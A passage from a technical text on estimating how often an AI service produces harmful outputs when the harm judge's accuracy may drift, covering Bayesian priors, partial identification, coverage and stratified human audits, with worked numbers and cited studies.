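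But the negatives came from 13 separate studies, and the statistician Will Fithian showed that their results varied too much to share a single specificity. Once he let specificity vary, the survey could no longer rule out an infection rate of zero. The extra samples gave a precise estimate of the average false-positive rate, but the survey's result depended on the rate in its own setting.

Gelman and Carpenter's hierarchical model allowed for this variation. They tried two half-normal distributions as the prior for how much accuracy varies between studies. Both make larger variation progressively less likely.

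| Scale of the prior on between-study spread (logit) | Sensitivity in the survey | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.07 to 1.00 | 0% to 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 to 0.96 | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The median infection rate was 1.6% in both cases. The 16% came from uncertainty about sensitivity, for which there were only three studies. Three results cannot rule out a very large spread in sensitivity, so the model allowed that the test might have missed more than nine in ten infections in Santa Clara. The prior on the spread in specificity mattered much less because there were 13 specificity studies.

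Gelman and Carpenter defend the narrower prior as reflecting what they already believed about such tests. At a spread of 0.3, a new study would have about a two-thirds chance of finding a sensitivity between 0.78 and 0.87. They add that a non-Bayesian analysis would need a similar constraint, and that pooling all the studies amounts to setting the spread to zero. Pugh, Levin and colleagues (2023) explicitly make this zero-spread assumption in *A hierarchical Bayesian model for estimating age-specific COVID-19 infection fatality rates*, where they assume that a test has the same accuracy at every site that uses it.

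A scale of 0.3 would be much too tight for some tests. *A Bayesian approach to sharing information on sensitivity* (Dias, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies of one cancer blood test that found sensitivities of 20.8%, 51.5% and 66.3%. On the logit scale these have a standard deviation of about 1.0, which would be almost impossible under a prior with a scale of 0.3. One study recruited people referred with symptoms and another recruited adults without regard to symptoms, so the spectrum effect probably explains part of the gap. A harm judge's sensitivity could change by a similar amount when it moves from staged attacks to real users.

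In the running example, the danger is smaller for f than for s. Raising τ for f from 0.3 to 0.7 points, the pessimistic value from the five target-model versions, raises the median harm rate from 0.61% to 0.82% and the upper limit from 1.10% to 1.42%. Even an f of zero would put the harm rate at only 0.015/0.90, or 1.67%, whereas a fall in s can keep raising the harm rate until s reaches the flag rate. A team with few groups should therefore think hardest about the prior on the spread of s when it reports an upper limit, and about the prior on the spread of f when it asks whether there is any harm at all. Gelman and Carpenter publish code for the model, and Gelman and Vehtari (2022) provide a more recent version in *Building up to a hierarchical model*.

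### Why more traffic does not settle the question

A large sample of live traffic can't overwhelm the prior here, as it would in most Bayesian analyses, because live flags measure only p, and p = f + (s − f)θ has three unknowns on its right-hand side. Different combinations of f and the harm rate θ predict the same flag rate, so more flags can't distinguish between them. Flags do rule out some values, since p must lie between f and s for any judge better than chance, but once the team knows p precisely, further traffic rules out nothing more.

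If τ for f is 0.3 points, the margin would be 0.78 points with 10,000 live outputs and 0.73 with a million, and it would still be 0.73 even with unlimited traffic. Halving τ would cut the margin to 0.45. The margin therefore depends far more on the assumed drift than on the amount of data.

Statisticians call a quantity nonidentified when different values of it predict the same data. Greenland (2010), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, argues that any analysis of such a quantity is part of a sensitivity analysis, and that a single result is only an example of what one could plausibly infer. He objects most to the usual practice of fixing the unknown at one value, which here means assuming zero drift. That assumption is also a prior, one that puts all its probability on a single point, and few people would defend it. He also criticizes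 hard limits, because they may exclude the true value and they treat every value inside them alike.

The objection to priors is that they can make a guess look like a measurement. A reader who sees an interval of "0.06% to 1.10%" cannot tell that most of its width came from a chosen τ. Greenland's answer is to vary the prior and show the results. He notes that even one plausible alternative can be enough to show that an apparently conclusive analysis is inconclusive. In the running example, a half-point rise in f is enough to show this for the standard interval.

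### What the 95% refers to

An ordinary 95% confidence interval should contain the truth in 95% of repeated samples, whatever the true values are. An interval built on a drift distribution lacks this guarantee, because its coverage depends on how much f actually drifted. The interval of plus or minus 0.73 points would contain the true harm rate less than 1% of the time if f had risen to 2.0%, but almost always if f had not moved.

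Gustafson and Greenland propose instead judging a method by how often its intervals contain the true value across many problems, each with its own true values. If those values follow the prior distribution, 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true value exactly 95% of the time on average, even when the data cannot identify the quantity being estimated. This guarantee depends on how well the prior matches reality, so they recommend simulating what happens when the two differ.

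One of the paper's examples is a survey of 500 people, some of whom do not respond. The analyst does not know how far non-respondents differ from respondents on the logit scale, but assumes the difference is between −2 and 2. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true rate.

| How the unknown really varies | Ignore the problem | Cover every value within the limits | Bayesian interval |
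|---|---|---|---|
| Between −2 and 2, as assumed | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| Between −3 and 3 | 30% | 93% | 80% |
| Between −1 and 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 95% | 71% |

The Bayesian interval was about 15% shorter than the one designed to cover every value within the limits, but it lost more coverage when the assumption about drift was too narrow. Both did far better than an interval that ignored drift.

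Another of their simulations resembles the judge problem more closely. In it, errors in recording who had been exposed to a risk distorted a comparison between sick and healthy people. Intervals that ignored the errors contained the true value 44% of the time. Fixing sensitivity and specificity at their most likely values raised this to 81%, but that method gave no answer in about a fifth of the datasets because the observed rates were impossible under the fixed values. Bayesian intervals with moderately wrong priors contained the true value 87% to 95% of the time.

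For the running example, the same check uses the margin of 0.73 points. Average coverage is 95% if f's drift has the assumed standard deviation of 0.3 points, nearly 100% if the standard deviation is 0.15, and 71% if it is 0.6. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points but f also rises by 0.3 points on average, coverage is about 85%. So in this example, assuming half the true standard deviation reduces coverage more than missing an average upward shift as large as τ.

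The average covers many separate drifts, which a single service may not experience. If f rose when a new target model launched and then remained at the higher level, twelve monthly reports would all contain the same error. A team that simulates several months together should draw the persistent part of the drift once and apply it to every month.

When drift is the same in two months, the change in the harm rate between them is easier to measure than the rate in either month. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) makes the same point about infection rates in two groups. Uncertainty about the test's accuracy affects both groups alike, so the difference is better determined than either rate. If the flag rate rose from 1.5% to 1.6% while s and f stayed at their live values, the harm rate would have risen by about 0.11 points, with a sampling margin of 0.04.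 The uncertain f cancels in the subtraction, though J still scales the result. If f changed between the two months, it would no longer cancel, and a rise of 0.1 points in f alone would produce the same increase in flags.

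## Setting limits on the drift and reporting the whole range

A team may have a rough idea of how far its judge's accuracy could have moved but be unable to defend a probability distribution for the change. For example, it might say only that live sensitivity lies between 0.60 and 0.95 and the live false-positive rate between 0.7% and 1.3%. These limits are its drift range. The team can then report every harm rate that fits both the limits and the observed flag rate. Econometricians call this approach partial identification and the resulting set of harm rates the identified set.

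Without limits on the drift, the approach gives no information. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that flags alone are compatible with every harm rate from 0% to 100%, because a judge that flagged 1.5% of outputs at random would produce the same data. Assuming the judge flags harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help, since the random judge meets that condition too. They also show that any method that always returns a single interval and covers the true rate 95% of the time, however accurate the judge is, must return the interval from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

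### Finding the ends of the range

The corrected harm rate, θ = (p − f) / (s − f), falls when either s or f rises, provided that p lies between them. If f is higher, false alarms account for more of the flags. If s is higher, it takes fewer harmful outputs to produce the flags that remain. The slopes are

- −(s − p) / (s − f)² for a change in f,
- −(p − f) / (s − f)² for a change in s,

and both are negative when f < p < s. The lowest harm rate therefore comes from the highest s and f, and the highest harm rate from the lowest s and f:

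lowest θ = (0.015 − 0.013) / (0.95 − 0.013) = 0.21%

highest θ = (0.015 − 0.007) / (0.60 − 0.007) = 1.35%.

The identified set runs from 0.21% to 1.35%, and every rate in that range fits some pair of values of s and f inside the limits. Varying f alone, with s fixed at 0.90, gives 0.23% to 0.90%, and varying s alone, with f fixed at 1.0%, gives 0.53% to 0.85%. The lower end of the full range depends almost entirely on f, while the upper end requires both s and f to have fallen.

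A team might prefer to state only worst cases: the judge catches at least 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags at most 1.3% of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues then give a lower end of (p − highest f) / (1 − highest f) and an upper end of p / lowest s. The range becomes 0.20% to 2.5%. The upper end nearly doubles because f could now be zero, in which case every flagged output would be harmful. Teams can easily forget to set a lower limit on f, since fewer false alarms sound like good news, but that limit narrows the range considerably.

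Chen and colleagues prove that their range is as narrow as a yes-or-no flag and those two limits allow. A judge that gives graded scores can narrow it further. Suppose 0.5% of outputs score 1, 2% score 0.5 and the rest score 0, and the team is confident that harmful outputs score at least 0.75 on average. Based only on the mean score of 0.015, the harm rate could be as high as 0.015/0.75, or 2%. But only 0.5% of outputs score 1, and any other harmful output scores at most 0.5. If 1% of outputs are harmful, their average score is at most 0.75, and at any higher rate it would be below 0.75, so the upper end of the range is 1%.

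Using several judges can also narrow the range if the team sets accuracy limits for each one. Chen and colleagues applied this approach to toxic text with three language models, and roughly halved the range's width by using limits for each model instead of counting votes. Their method does not require the models' errors to be independent, which matters because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

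### What the flag rate rules out

The observed flag rate can rule out some of the values a team has allowed. If the judge is better than chance, the flag rate must lie between f and s, because it is a weighted average of the two. The flag rate in the running example is 1.5%, so f cannot exceed 1.5%, and if f equals 1.5%, the harm rate is zero. A team that had set its upper limit for f at 2.0% could lower that limit to 1.5%, and the identified set for the harm rate would then run from 0% to 1.35%.

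The condition "better than chance" is necessary because an f of 2.0% and an s of 0.01 could also produce a flag rate of 1.5%, with half of all outputs harmful. That judge would flag harmful outputs less often than harmless ones. Edwards and colleagues show which pairs of sensitivity and specificity are possible when 30% of disease test results are positive. If specificity is above 0.7, sensitivity must be at least 0.3. They advise analysts to leave incompatible pairs out of a sensitivity analysis.

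The team can also learn from how much of its stated range for f the flag rate excludes. A flag rate of 0.8% would exclude most of that range, leaving only 0.7% to 0.8%. The harm rate would be between 0% and 0.17%, but the team should ask whether it had set its limits too high. At a flag rate of 0.6%, no pair would fit, so the identified set would be empty. At least one limit would have to be wrong, unless sampling error explained the gap.

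Any f from zero to 1.5% passes the check, so the team cannot use it to find out whether its lower limit for f is too high.

### Adding sampling error

The identified set is the range of harm rates that would remain possible even with unlimited data. If the limits apply directly to the live values of s and f, only the flag rate has sampling error. With a million outputs, that error widens the range only slightly, to 0.19%–1.38%.

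More often, a team sets limits on the drift and adds them to its validation estimates. Suppose it allows f to move by 0.3 points in either direction, and s to fall by up to 0.30 or rise by up to 0.05. The range is still 0.21% to 1.35%, but both ends now have sampling error from the validation set. The standard error is 0.15 points at the lower end and 0.24 at the upper end, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate of f.

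The team must then decide whether its interval should cover the whole identified set or only the true harm rate. An interval for the set should contain all of it in 95% of repeated samples, but could miss part of the set at either end. The team therefore allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and extends the estimated set by 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0% to 1.81%. An interval for the harm rate need only contain the true rate, a single point in the set. If the set is wide, that point cannot be close to both ends, so sampling error can realistically cause a miss at only one of them. The team can then allow a 5% chance of error at each end, which reduces the multiplier to 1.645 and gives 0% to 1.74%.

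The smaller multiplier fails when the limits are very tight. With no drift allowed, the set shrinks to a point that sampling error can miss on either side, and 1.645 gives only 90% coverage. Imbens and Manski solved this in 2004 by choosing the multiplier c so that

Φ(c + Δ/σ) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the width of the set and σ is the larger of the two standard errors. The multiplier is 1.96 when the set has no width, but falls to 1.68 once the set is one standard error wide. In the running example the set is almost five standard errors wide, so 1.645 is accurate enough.

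Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, also builds intervals that cover each point in the set. He requires this coverage to hold uniformly across the possible data distributions, because a method that is correct only in the limit for each distribution can have very low coverage at any finite sample size.

### How much drift would change the decision

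A team that finds it hard to set limits can start from the decision and work backwards. Suppose it would intervene if the harm rate reached 1%. Setting θ to 1% in the flag-rate equation gives the pairs of s and f at which the harm rate is exactly at the threshold:

0.015 = 0.01s + 0.99f.

| Live false-positive rate | Sensitivity at which the harm rate reaches 1% |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.51 |
| 0.9% | 0.61 |
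| 0.8% | 0.71 |
| 0.7% | 0.81 |
| 0.61% | 0.90 |

If the false-positive rate f stayed the same, sensitivity s would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.51. If s stayed the same, f would have to fall from 1.0% to about 0.61%. These are the tipping points for each rate on its own. If both rates fell together, as they would if the judge became less likely to flag anything, smaller changes would be enough, such as a fall in f to 0.8% and in s to 0.71.

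The team can now ask whether such changes are plausible, which is easier than choosing limits with no purpose in mind. A sensitivity of 0.51 would be far outside the variation between the five target-model versions, but the evasive phrasing in the earlier example reduced the judge's sensitivity to almost exactly that level. A team that worries about evasion therefore cannot dismiss this tipping point.

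The same equation can convert a harm threshold into a flag-rate threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. With the validation values of s and f, a harm rate of 1% corresponds to a flag rate of 1.89%. The test lowers this threshold to allow for sampling error, mainly in the judge's estimated accuracy. In the running example, it falls to 1.66% at the 5% significance level. The observed flag rate of 1.5% is below that, so the service would pass.

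That result assumes no drift. If the judge's accuracy can vary across the drift range, a harm rate of 1% could produce any flag rate from 1.29% to 2.24%. Ignoring sampling error, the team could conclude that harm is under the 1% threshold only if the flag rate were below 1.29%, and over it only if the flag rate were above 2.24%. With a flag rate of 1.5%, the team can't tell whether harm is under the threshold, even though the test without drift gives a clear pass.

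### Choosing which quantity to limit

The choice of quantity to limit can matter as much as the limits themselves. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2021) estimates how many people had COVID-19 in early 2020, when only a small, unrepresentative group had been tested. It assumes that the test had no false positives, that its sensitivity was between 0.70 and 0.95, and that infected people were at least as likely as uninfected people to be tested.

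An earlier analysis by Manski and Molinari had instead assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. The table shows the infection rates that each set of assumptions allows.

| Place and date | Limits on sensitivity | Limits on correct negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 16 March | 0.0% to 13.1% | 0.0% to 45.5% |
| New York, 24 April | 1.5% to 51.9% | 1.7% to 61.8% |
| Italy, 24 April | 0.3% to 16.9% | 0.6% to 47.1% |

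Stoye points out that the limits on correct negatives partly determine the answer in advance. If as many as 40% of negative results could be wrong, the upper end of the range can never fall below 40%, even if nobody tests positive. In Illinois, the limits also implied a sensitivity between 0.20 and 0.50, well below what medical studies suggested. For Italy, Stoye's narrower ranges put the share of infected people who died at no less than 0.26%. The earlier limits allowed a share as low as 0.10%, close to the "flu-like" figures that some people were suggesting at the time.

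A team with a harm judge could make the same mistake. Suppose it assumes that between 0.5% and 2% of unflagged outputs are harmful. The harm rate then cannot be below 0.49%, even if every flagged output is harmless. Since only 1.5% of outputs are flagged, the assumption also limits the judge's sensitivity to at most about 0.75. The team should not make this assumption unless it would also accept that limit on sensitivity.

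Stoye's ranges are also wide partly because he had to allow for people who were never tested. For Italy, assuming that the odds of being tested were at least five times as high for infected people as for uninfected people lowered the upper end from 16.9% to 5.1%, though Stoye regards a factor of five as restrictive. The judge in the running example reads every output, so the team does not need an assumption of this kind. If the judge read only outputs that had already raised suspicion, the team would need a similar assumption about how the service selects them.

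### When sensitivity and the false-positive rate are linked

The corner calculation treats the limits as a rectangle, in which any allowed s can occur with any allowed f. If the two are linked, this makes the range wider than necessary. Obradović studies a link that arises when researchers check a new test against an imperfect reference test, because their data then allow only certain combinations of sensitivity and specificity.

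In one of his examples, the reference test's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. Both tests are positive for 45% of people, both are negative for 45%, and they disagree on the other 10%. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, but here they must be equal. If the new test then gives 30% positive results in another population, prevalence there is between 16.7% and 30%. Allowing every combination in the full rectangle would widen that range to 12.5% to 37.5%. With 50% positive results, prevalence is exactly 50% if the two values are equal, compared with 37.5% to 62.5% for the rectangle.

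The changes in a harm judge's s and f could be linked. If the judge has only become better or worse at telling harmful traffic from harmless traffic, the possible pairs might lie on a straight line from s = 0.95 and f = 0.7% to s = 0.60 and f = 1.3%. The harm rate is then between 0.34% and 0.85%. This range is less than half as wide as the original and entirely below the 1% threshold.

If the judge has instead become more or less willing to flag anything, the link does not narrow the range, because the original extremes came from s and f rising or falling together. A team should use a link only if it has evidence about the kind of drift. The rectangle is wider but remains valid under either kind.

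### Traffic with no usable labels

Limits are also useful when the validation set does not cover part of the traffic. Ameur and colleagues split traffic into the part where the judge's accuracy is known and the part where it is not. They correct the known part as usual and let the rate in the unknown part be anything from 0% to 100%. If the known part contributes ν to the overall rate and the unknown part makes up a share ρ of traffic, the overall rate lies between ν and ν + ρ. They call this range a support-failure set.

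In their example, ν is 0.445 and 20% of an AI agent's task records lack support, so its success rate is between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate was 0.525. Extrapolating the judge's accuracy from short records to the rest gave 0.431, which is below that range, so in this case the data were enough to rule it out.

Such a wide set is less useful when harm is rare. If a language with no usable labels makes up 1% of traffic, the upper end rises by one percentage point, almost twice the original estimate of 0.56%. Even a weak limit on the judge's accuracy in that language can narrow the set considerably. Suppose the judge flags 3% of the language's outputs and the team is confident that the judge catches at least half of the harmful ones. Then at most 6% of the language's outputs are harmful, and they add no more than 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate.

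These extra limits need a justification from outside the data they supplement. Ameur and colleagues insist on this for another method, which uses three judges and no human labels. If the judges' errors are independent, an analyst can calculate the true rate from their pattern of agreement. If the errors are related, the analyst can set a limit on how far the pattern departs from independence and report a range. In a simulated example, assuming independence gave an estimate of 0.502 when the true rate was 0.525, while a limit matched to the simulation gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597. The analyst cannot determine the limit from the same three judges' verdicts. Ameur and colleagues say it must come from separate human labels, tests on altered examples that the analyst has held back, or a range registered in advance. Without one of these, they recommend showing how the result changes with the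 limit.

### Limits that serve a different purpose

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also sets limits on s and f, but to make a single estimate more precise. Maximum likelihood finds the harm rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make the data most probable. The paper's constrained version searches only within the limits, which stops a small labelled sample from producing implausible values. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not divide the data into strata. A version with strata reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

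Their limits are 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from human labels on outputs from the same population as the unlabelled ones. In the running example, this would put f between about 0.86% and 1.19%. That range is narrower than the usual 95% interval for sampling error alone, so it makes no allowance for drift. If the live false-positive rate were 1.5%, the range would exclude it.

In Shen and colleagues' analysis, slightly wrong assumptions about s and f cause a bias that remains however much data the team collects. The gain in precision shrinks as data accumulates, so the constrained estimate eventually becomes worse than the unconstrained one. The method suits a team that has few labels and no reason to expect drift. A team should not reuse the method's limits as a drift range.

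### Are limits safer than a probability distribution?

Setting limits on drift requires fewer claims than assigning it a probability distribution. A team that reports 0.21% to 1.35% does not have to say whether an f of 0.8% is more likely than one of 1.2%, and a reader who disagrees with a limit can replace it and redo two divisions. The range also remains valid if s and f drift together unexpectedly within their limits. A probability distribution gives a narrower range partly because it treats extreme drift in both as unlikely.

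The limits are still judgements, however, and the team may have little basis for them. If f drifts with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a range of 0.7% to 1.3% would contain its live value only about two-thirds of the time. Covering 95% of that drift would take limits of about 0.4% and 1.6%. With those limits, and excluding values of f above the flag rate, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1.83%. Hard limits can also produce a range that misses the true harm rate when f is just outside them. If f were 1.4% and s were 0.90, the true harm rate would be 0.11%, and the range starting at 0.21% would miss it however much traffic the judge read.

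Obradović answers a similar complaint about assumed accuracy by pointing out that the usual practice of treating the reference test as perfect assumes at least as much. This reply, like Greenland's objection to assuming zero drift, is a good argument against ignoring drift, but it does not show that any particular limits are right.

Showing several ranges makes the role of judgement easier to see. Stoye does this by tightening one assumption step by step. The equivalent for the running example is below.

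| Live false-positive rate | Live sensitivity | Harm rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.43% to 0.71% |
| 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.32% to 0.94% |
| 0.7% to 1.3% | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.21% to 1.35% |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0% to 2.02% |

The limits in the second row imply that harm is below 1%, before allowing for sampling error, but those in the third row do not. The two sets of limits differ by only 0.1 points at each end for f and by 15 points at the lower end for s. Further evidence about the judge could show which set is right.

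When the range includes the threshold, the data give no reason to prefer the midpoint (0.78% in the third row), which depends only on where the team set its limits. Ameur and colleagues simulated a case in which the true rates were away from the centres of their intervals. Ranking AI agents by midpoint never gave the exact order in 1,000 runs.

Stoye notes that a range may not determine the best action, so a decision may also require a rule for acting under ambiguity. One such rule, minimax regret, chooses the action whose worst possible mistake is least serious. Suppose the seriousness of a mistake is proportional to the distance between the true harm rate and the 1% threshold. Intervening when the rate is only 0.21% would be a mistake of 0.79 percentage points, while failing to intervene when it is 1.35% would be a mistake of 0.35 points. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious per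 point, the team should not intervene. The team should intervene if a point of missed harm is more than about 2.3 times as serious as a point of unnecessary intervention.

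## Labelling a random sample of live traffic

The range of 0.21% to 1.35% is wide because nobody has checked the judge's accuracy on live traffic. A team that can read live outputs can choose some at random, have people label them, and estimate the harm rate directly from those labels. This estimate doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate, so drift in either doesn't affect it. The team must know each output's probability of selection, and that probability must be above zero for every output. A sample that meets both conditions is called an audit sample.

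### A simple random audit

Suppose the team labels 2,000 of the month's million outputs, chosen uniformly at random. At a harm rate of 0.56%, about 11 will be harmful. The exact binomial interval for 11 in 2,000 is 0.27% to 0.98%. This is only slightly wider than the standard interval of 0.25% to 0.87%, which required 5,500 validation labels and is valid only if the judge's accuracy has not changed.

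The team can also use the audit to bound the harm rate in the case where flags could not. If the false-positive rate had risen to 1.5% and the service produced no harm, the labellers would find no harmful outputs in the sample of 2,000, and the team could put the harm rate below about 0.15%.

A precise estimate takes many labels when harm is rare, because precision depends on how many harmful outputs the sample contains. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points either way would take about 21,500 labels.

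Even so, random labels can be a better use of labelling effort than validation labels. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared using human labels to audit a model's answers directly with using them to measure a judge's error rates so that its verdicts can be corrected. Eight language models checked one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which made 56 pairs of model and judge. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs, even without counting the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge on.

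By the same formula, measuring the judge's accuracy in the running example takes about 2.3 times as many labels as a random audit of equal precision, even with no drift and the best mix of validation labels. False alarms, at 1% of harmless outputs, are more common than harm, so estimating their rate takes more labels than estimating the harm rate directly. However, a team can reuse validation labels every month if it is willing to assume that the judge's accuracy is stable, whereas audit labels apply only to the traffic they came from.

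### Splitting the labels between flagged and unflagged traffic

A simple random sample of 2,000 contains only about 30 flagged outputs, yet 90% of the harm is among the flags. The team can do better by dividing traffic into two strata, flagged and unflagged, and drawing 1,000 outputs from each. It estimates the harmful share of each stratum and weights it by the stratum's share of traffic:

harm rate = 0.015 × (harmful share of flagged) + 0.985 × (harmful share of unflagged).

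About 337 of the 1,000 flagged outputs will be harmful. Harmful flagged outputs therefore make up 0.015 × 0.337, or 0.51%, of traffic. The margin of error is only 0.04 percentage points, because any error in the harmful share is also multiplied by 0.015.

The harm rate in the unflagged part is much harder to estimate. If the judge's sensitivity is still 0.90, about 560 of the 985,000 unflagged outputs are harmful, or one in 1,750. A sample of 1,000 will contain none of them 57% of the time. Even if 0.3% of unflagged outputs were harmful, a sample of this size would contain none one time in twenty. The flagged part therefore sets the lower limit on the overall harm rate at about 0.46%, and the harm the judge could have missed raises the upper limit to about 0.84%.

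The usual normal formula hides this. When the unflagged sample contains no harmful output, its estimated variance is zero, and the formula gives an interval of 0.46% to 0.55%, which excludes the true rate. Over repeated audits, this nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 60% of the time. Using an exact binomial limit for the unflagged stratum avoids this problem.

Each of the 1,000 unflagged outputs in the sample represents 985 outputs, so each missed harmful output the labellers find raises the estimate by 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is right on average, but in any one month it will be a little too low or much too high.

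The same 1,000 labels are good for detecting a serious loss of sensitivity. In the earlier example of an evasive phrasing, the judge would leave roughly 5,060 harmful outputs unflagged, and the sample would contain about five of them. The chance of finding none would be under 1%.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a real audit of this kind, which looked for faulty reference answers in a benchmark of 508 database questions. Human reviewers checked all 73 questions that an automatic process had flagged and confirmed 40 as faulty. They also checked random samples of 40 from two unflagged groups. The weighted estimate was that 17.5% of the benchmark was faulty, with an interval from 12.2% to 22.8%. Three-quarters of the variance came from the 305 questions that had never raised suspicion. In the running example, the unflagged stratum accounts for over 90% of the variance, because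 that stratum is a larger share of the total and problems in it are rarer.

### Using the judge's verdicts without trusting them

Stratifying by flag uses the judge to decide where to look. A team that already has a simple random sample can instead bring in the judge afterwards, through prediction-powered inference. The basic estimator is the difference estimator from the earlier comparison:

harm rate = live flag rate − average of (flag − human label) in the audit sample.

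Flags and labels are 1 or 0, so the second term is the amount by which the judge overstates harm. The overstatement measured on old validation labels differed from the overstatement in live traffic. When the labels come from a random sample of live traffic, the overstatement in the sample matches the overstatement in all live traffic on average, regardless of the judge's accuracy.

A poor judge makes the prediction-powered estimate noisier but does not shift it. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.60 and its false-positive rate rose to 5%, the flag rate would be 5.3%, and a correction using the old error rates would give a harm rate of 4.8%. The prediction-powered estimate from 2,000 random labels would still be centred on the true rate of 0.56%, but its standard error would be 0.50 points, compared with 0.23 for the original judge.

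Even the original judge makes this basic version noisier than ignoring the judge altogether. A tuned version, known as PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ chosen to minimize the variance:

harm rate = harmful share of audit sample + λ × (live flag rate − flag rate in audit sample).

If the audit sample happens to contain a larger share of flagged outputs than live traffic does, it probably also contains too large a share of harmful outputs, and the second term lowers the estimate. In the running example, the best λ is 0.34, roughly the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. If the judge flags at random, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The table gives the standard error from 2,000 randomly chosen labels, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.01.

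| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with s and f measured on the audit sample | 0.26 points |
| Basic prediction-powered estimator | 0.23 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.17 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimator | 0.14 points |

In their comparison of estimators for noisy judges, Chen and colleagues prove that the basic prediction-powered estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random labels. They also show that when verdicts are yes or no, the tuned version is as precise as any estimator can be in this setting. Here it improves precision as much as adding about 43% more human labels would. This gain is real but modest compared with that from sampling flagged outputs more heavily.

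### Weighting labels by their sampling probability

When the team selects outputs with different probabilities, the estimator has to correct for the difference. Inverse-probability weighting does this by counting each label as 1/φ outputs, where φ is the probability of selecting that output. In the half-and-half audit, φ is 1/15 for flagged outputs and 1/985 for unflagged ones.

Ameur and colleagues use an augmented form of the weighting that also takes in predictions. A model predicts how likely each output is to be harmful, based on the judge's verdict and features such as length. The estimate is the average, over all live outputs, of

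prediction + (1/φ) × (human label − prediction),

where the second term applies only to outputs that people labelled.

The second term corrects for wrong predictions. Suppose the model predicts that all 15,000 outputs in the flagged stratum are harmful. The labellers find that 663 of the 1,000 sampled flags are harmless, and each stands for 15 outputs, so the second term subtracts 9,945 and leaves 5,055. If the model had predicted no harm at all, the starting total would be zero and the 337 harmful labels would add 5,055, giving the same estimate. The estimate is less noisy when predictions within a stratum are higher for outputs that are more likely to be harmful, because the weights then multiply smaller corrections.

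This result depends on two conditions. First, the probabilities must be the ones actually used, so the team must record φ when it draws the sample. Second, the prediction for an output must not depend on that output's own label. Ameur and colleagues ensure this by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model fitted on the others.

### Where to spend the labels

For a fixed number of labels, Neyman allocation minimises the variance by giving each stratum labels in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of harm within it. The table compares four ways of dividing 2,000 labels. The last column assumes that the labellers find no harm in the unflagged sample.

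| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Standard error | Upper limit if no missed harm turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (proportional to traffic) | 1,970 | 0.14 points | 0.91% |
| 463 (Neyman) | 1,537 | 0.07 points | 0.76% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.08 points | 0.84% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.11 points | 1.13% |

An equal split is close to the best in the running example, but it can do poorly elsewhere. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with numbers proportional to group size and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Most answers fell into a few large groups, so equal numbers wasted labels on small groups that hardly affected the total. In the running example, the small flagged group holds most of the harm, so it needs far more labels than a proportional split would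 give it.

A judge that gives scores lets a team divide the outputs more finely. Suppose that 20,000 outputs score just below the cut-off and contain 400 of the 560 missed harmful outputs. Treating them as a third stratum and reallocating the labels lowers the standard error from 0.07 to 0.05 points. But the new allocation is worse for ruling out harm that the judge cannot detect. Only about 1,120 labels go to the remaining 965,000 outputs, and if none of the labelled outputs is harmful, that stratum could still contain 0.26 points of harm, compared with 0.19 for all unflagged outputs under the two-way Neyman split. A team that mainly fears evasion should give the low-scoring traffic more labels than the formula assigns.

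This is also why every output needs a minimum sampling probability. If the team labelled only 50 of those 965,000 outputs, each would represent 19,300, and finding one harmful output would raise the estimate by 1.9 percentage points. If the team labelled none, it would be assuming that low-scoring outputs are harmless, which the audit was meant to test.

The best allocation depends on harmful shares the team does not yet know, so Ameur and colleagues estimate them from a small random pilot and then draw a second wave. Their rule makes φ proportional to the estimated standard deviation but keeps it at or above the chosen minimum. The minimum matters most when harm is rare. In the running example, a pilot of 200 unflagged outputs would find no harm about nine times in ten, and without a minimum the second wave would then include no unflagged outputs.

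The gain from this refinement was small in their simulations. The variance under uniform sampling was only 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation, and the two-wave rule reduced that excess to 1.8% with half a million records. However, success was common in those records. In the running example, moving from a simple random sample to the Neyman split cuts the variance by a factor of about six.

Labelling mainly the outputs that a model is unsure about has a similar weakness, because the model may be confidently wrong. One of the comparison methods in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) guards against this by mixing uncertainty-based sampling with uniform sampling.

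### How well audits have worked

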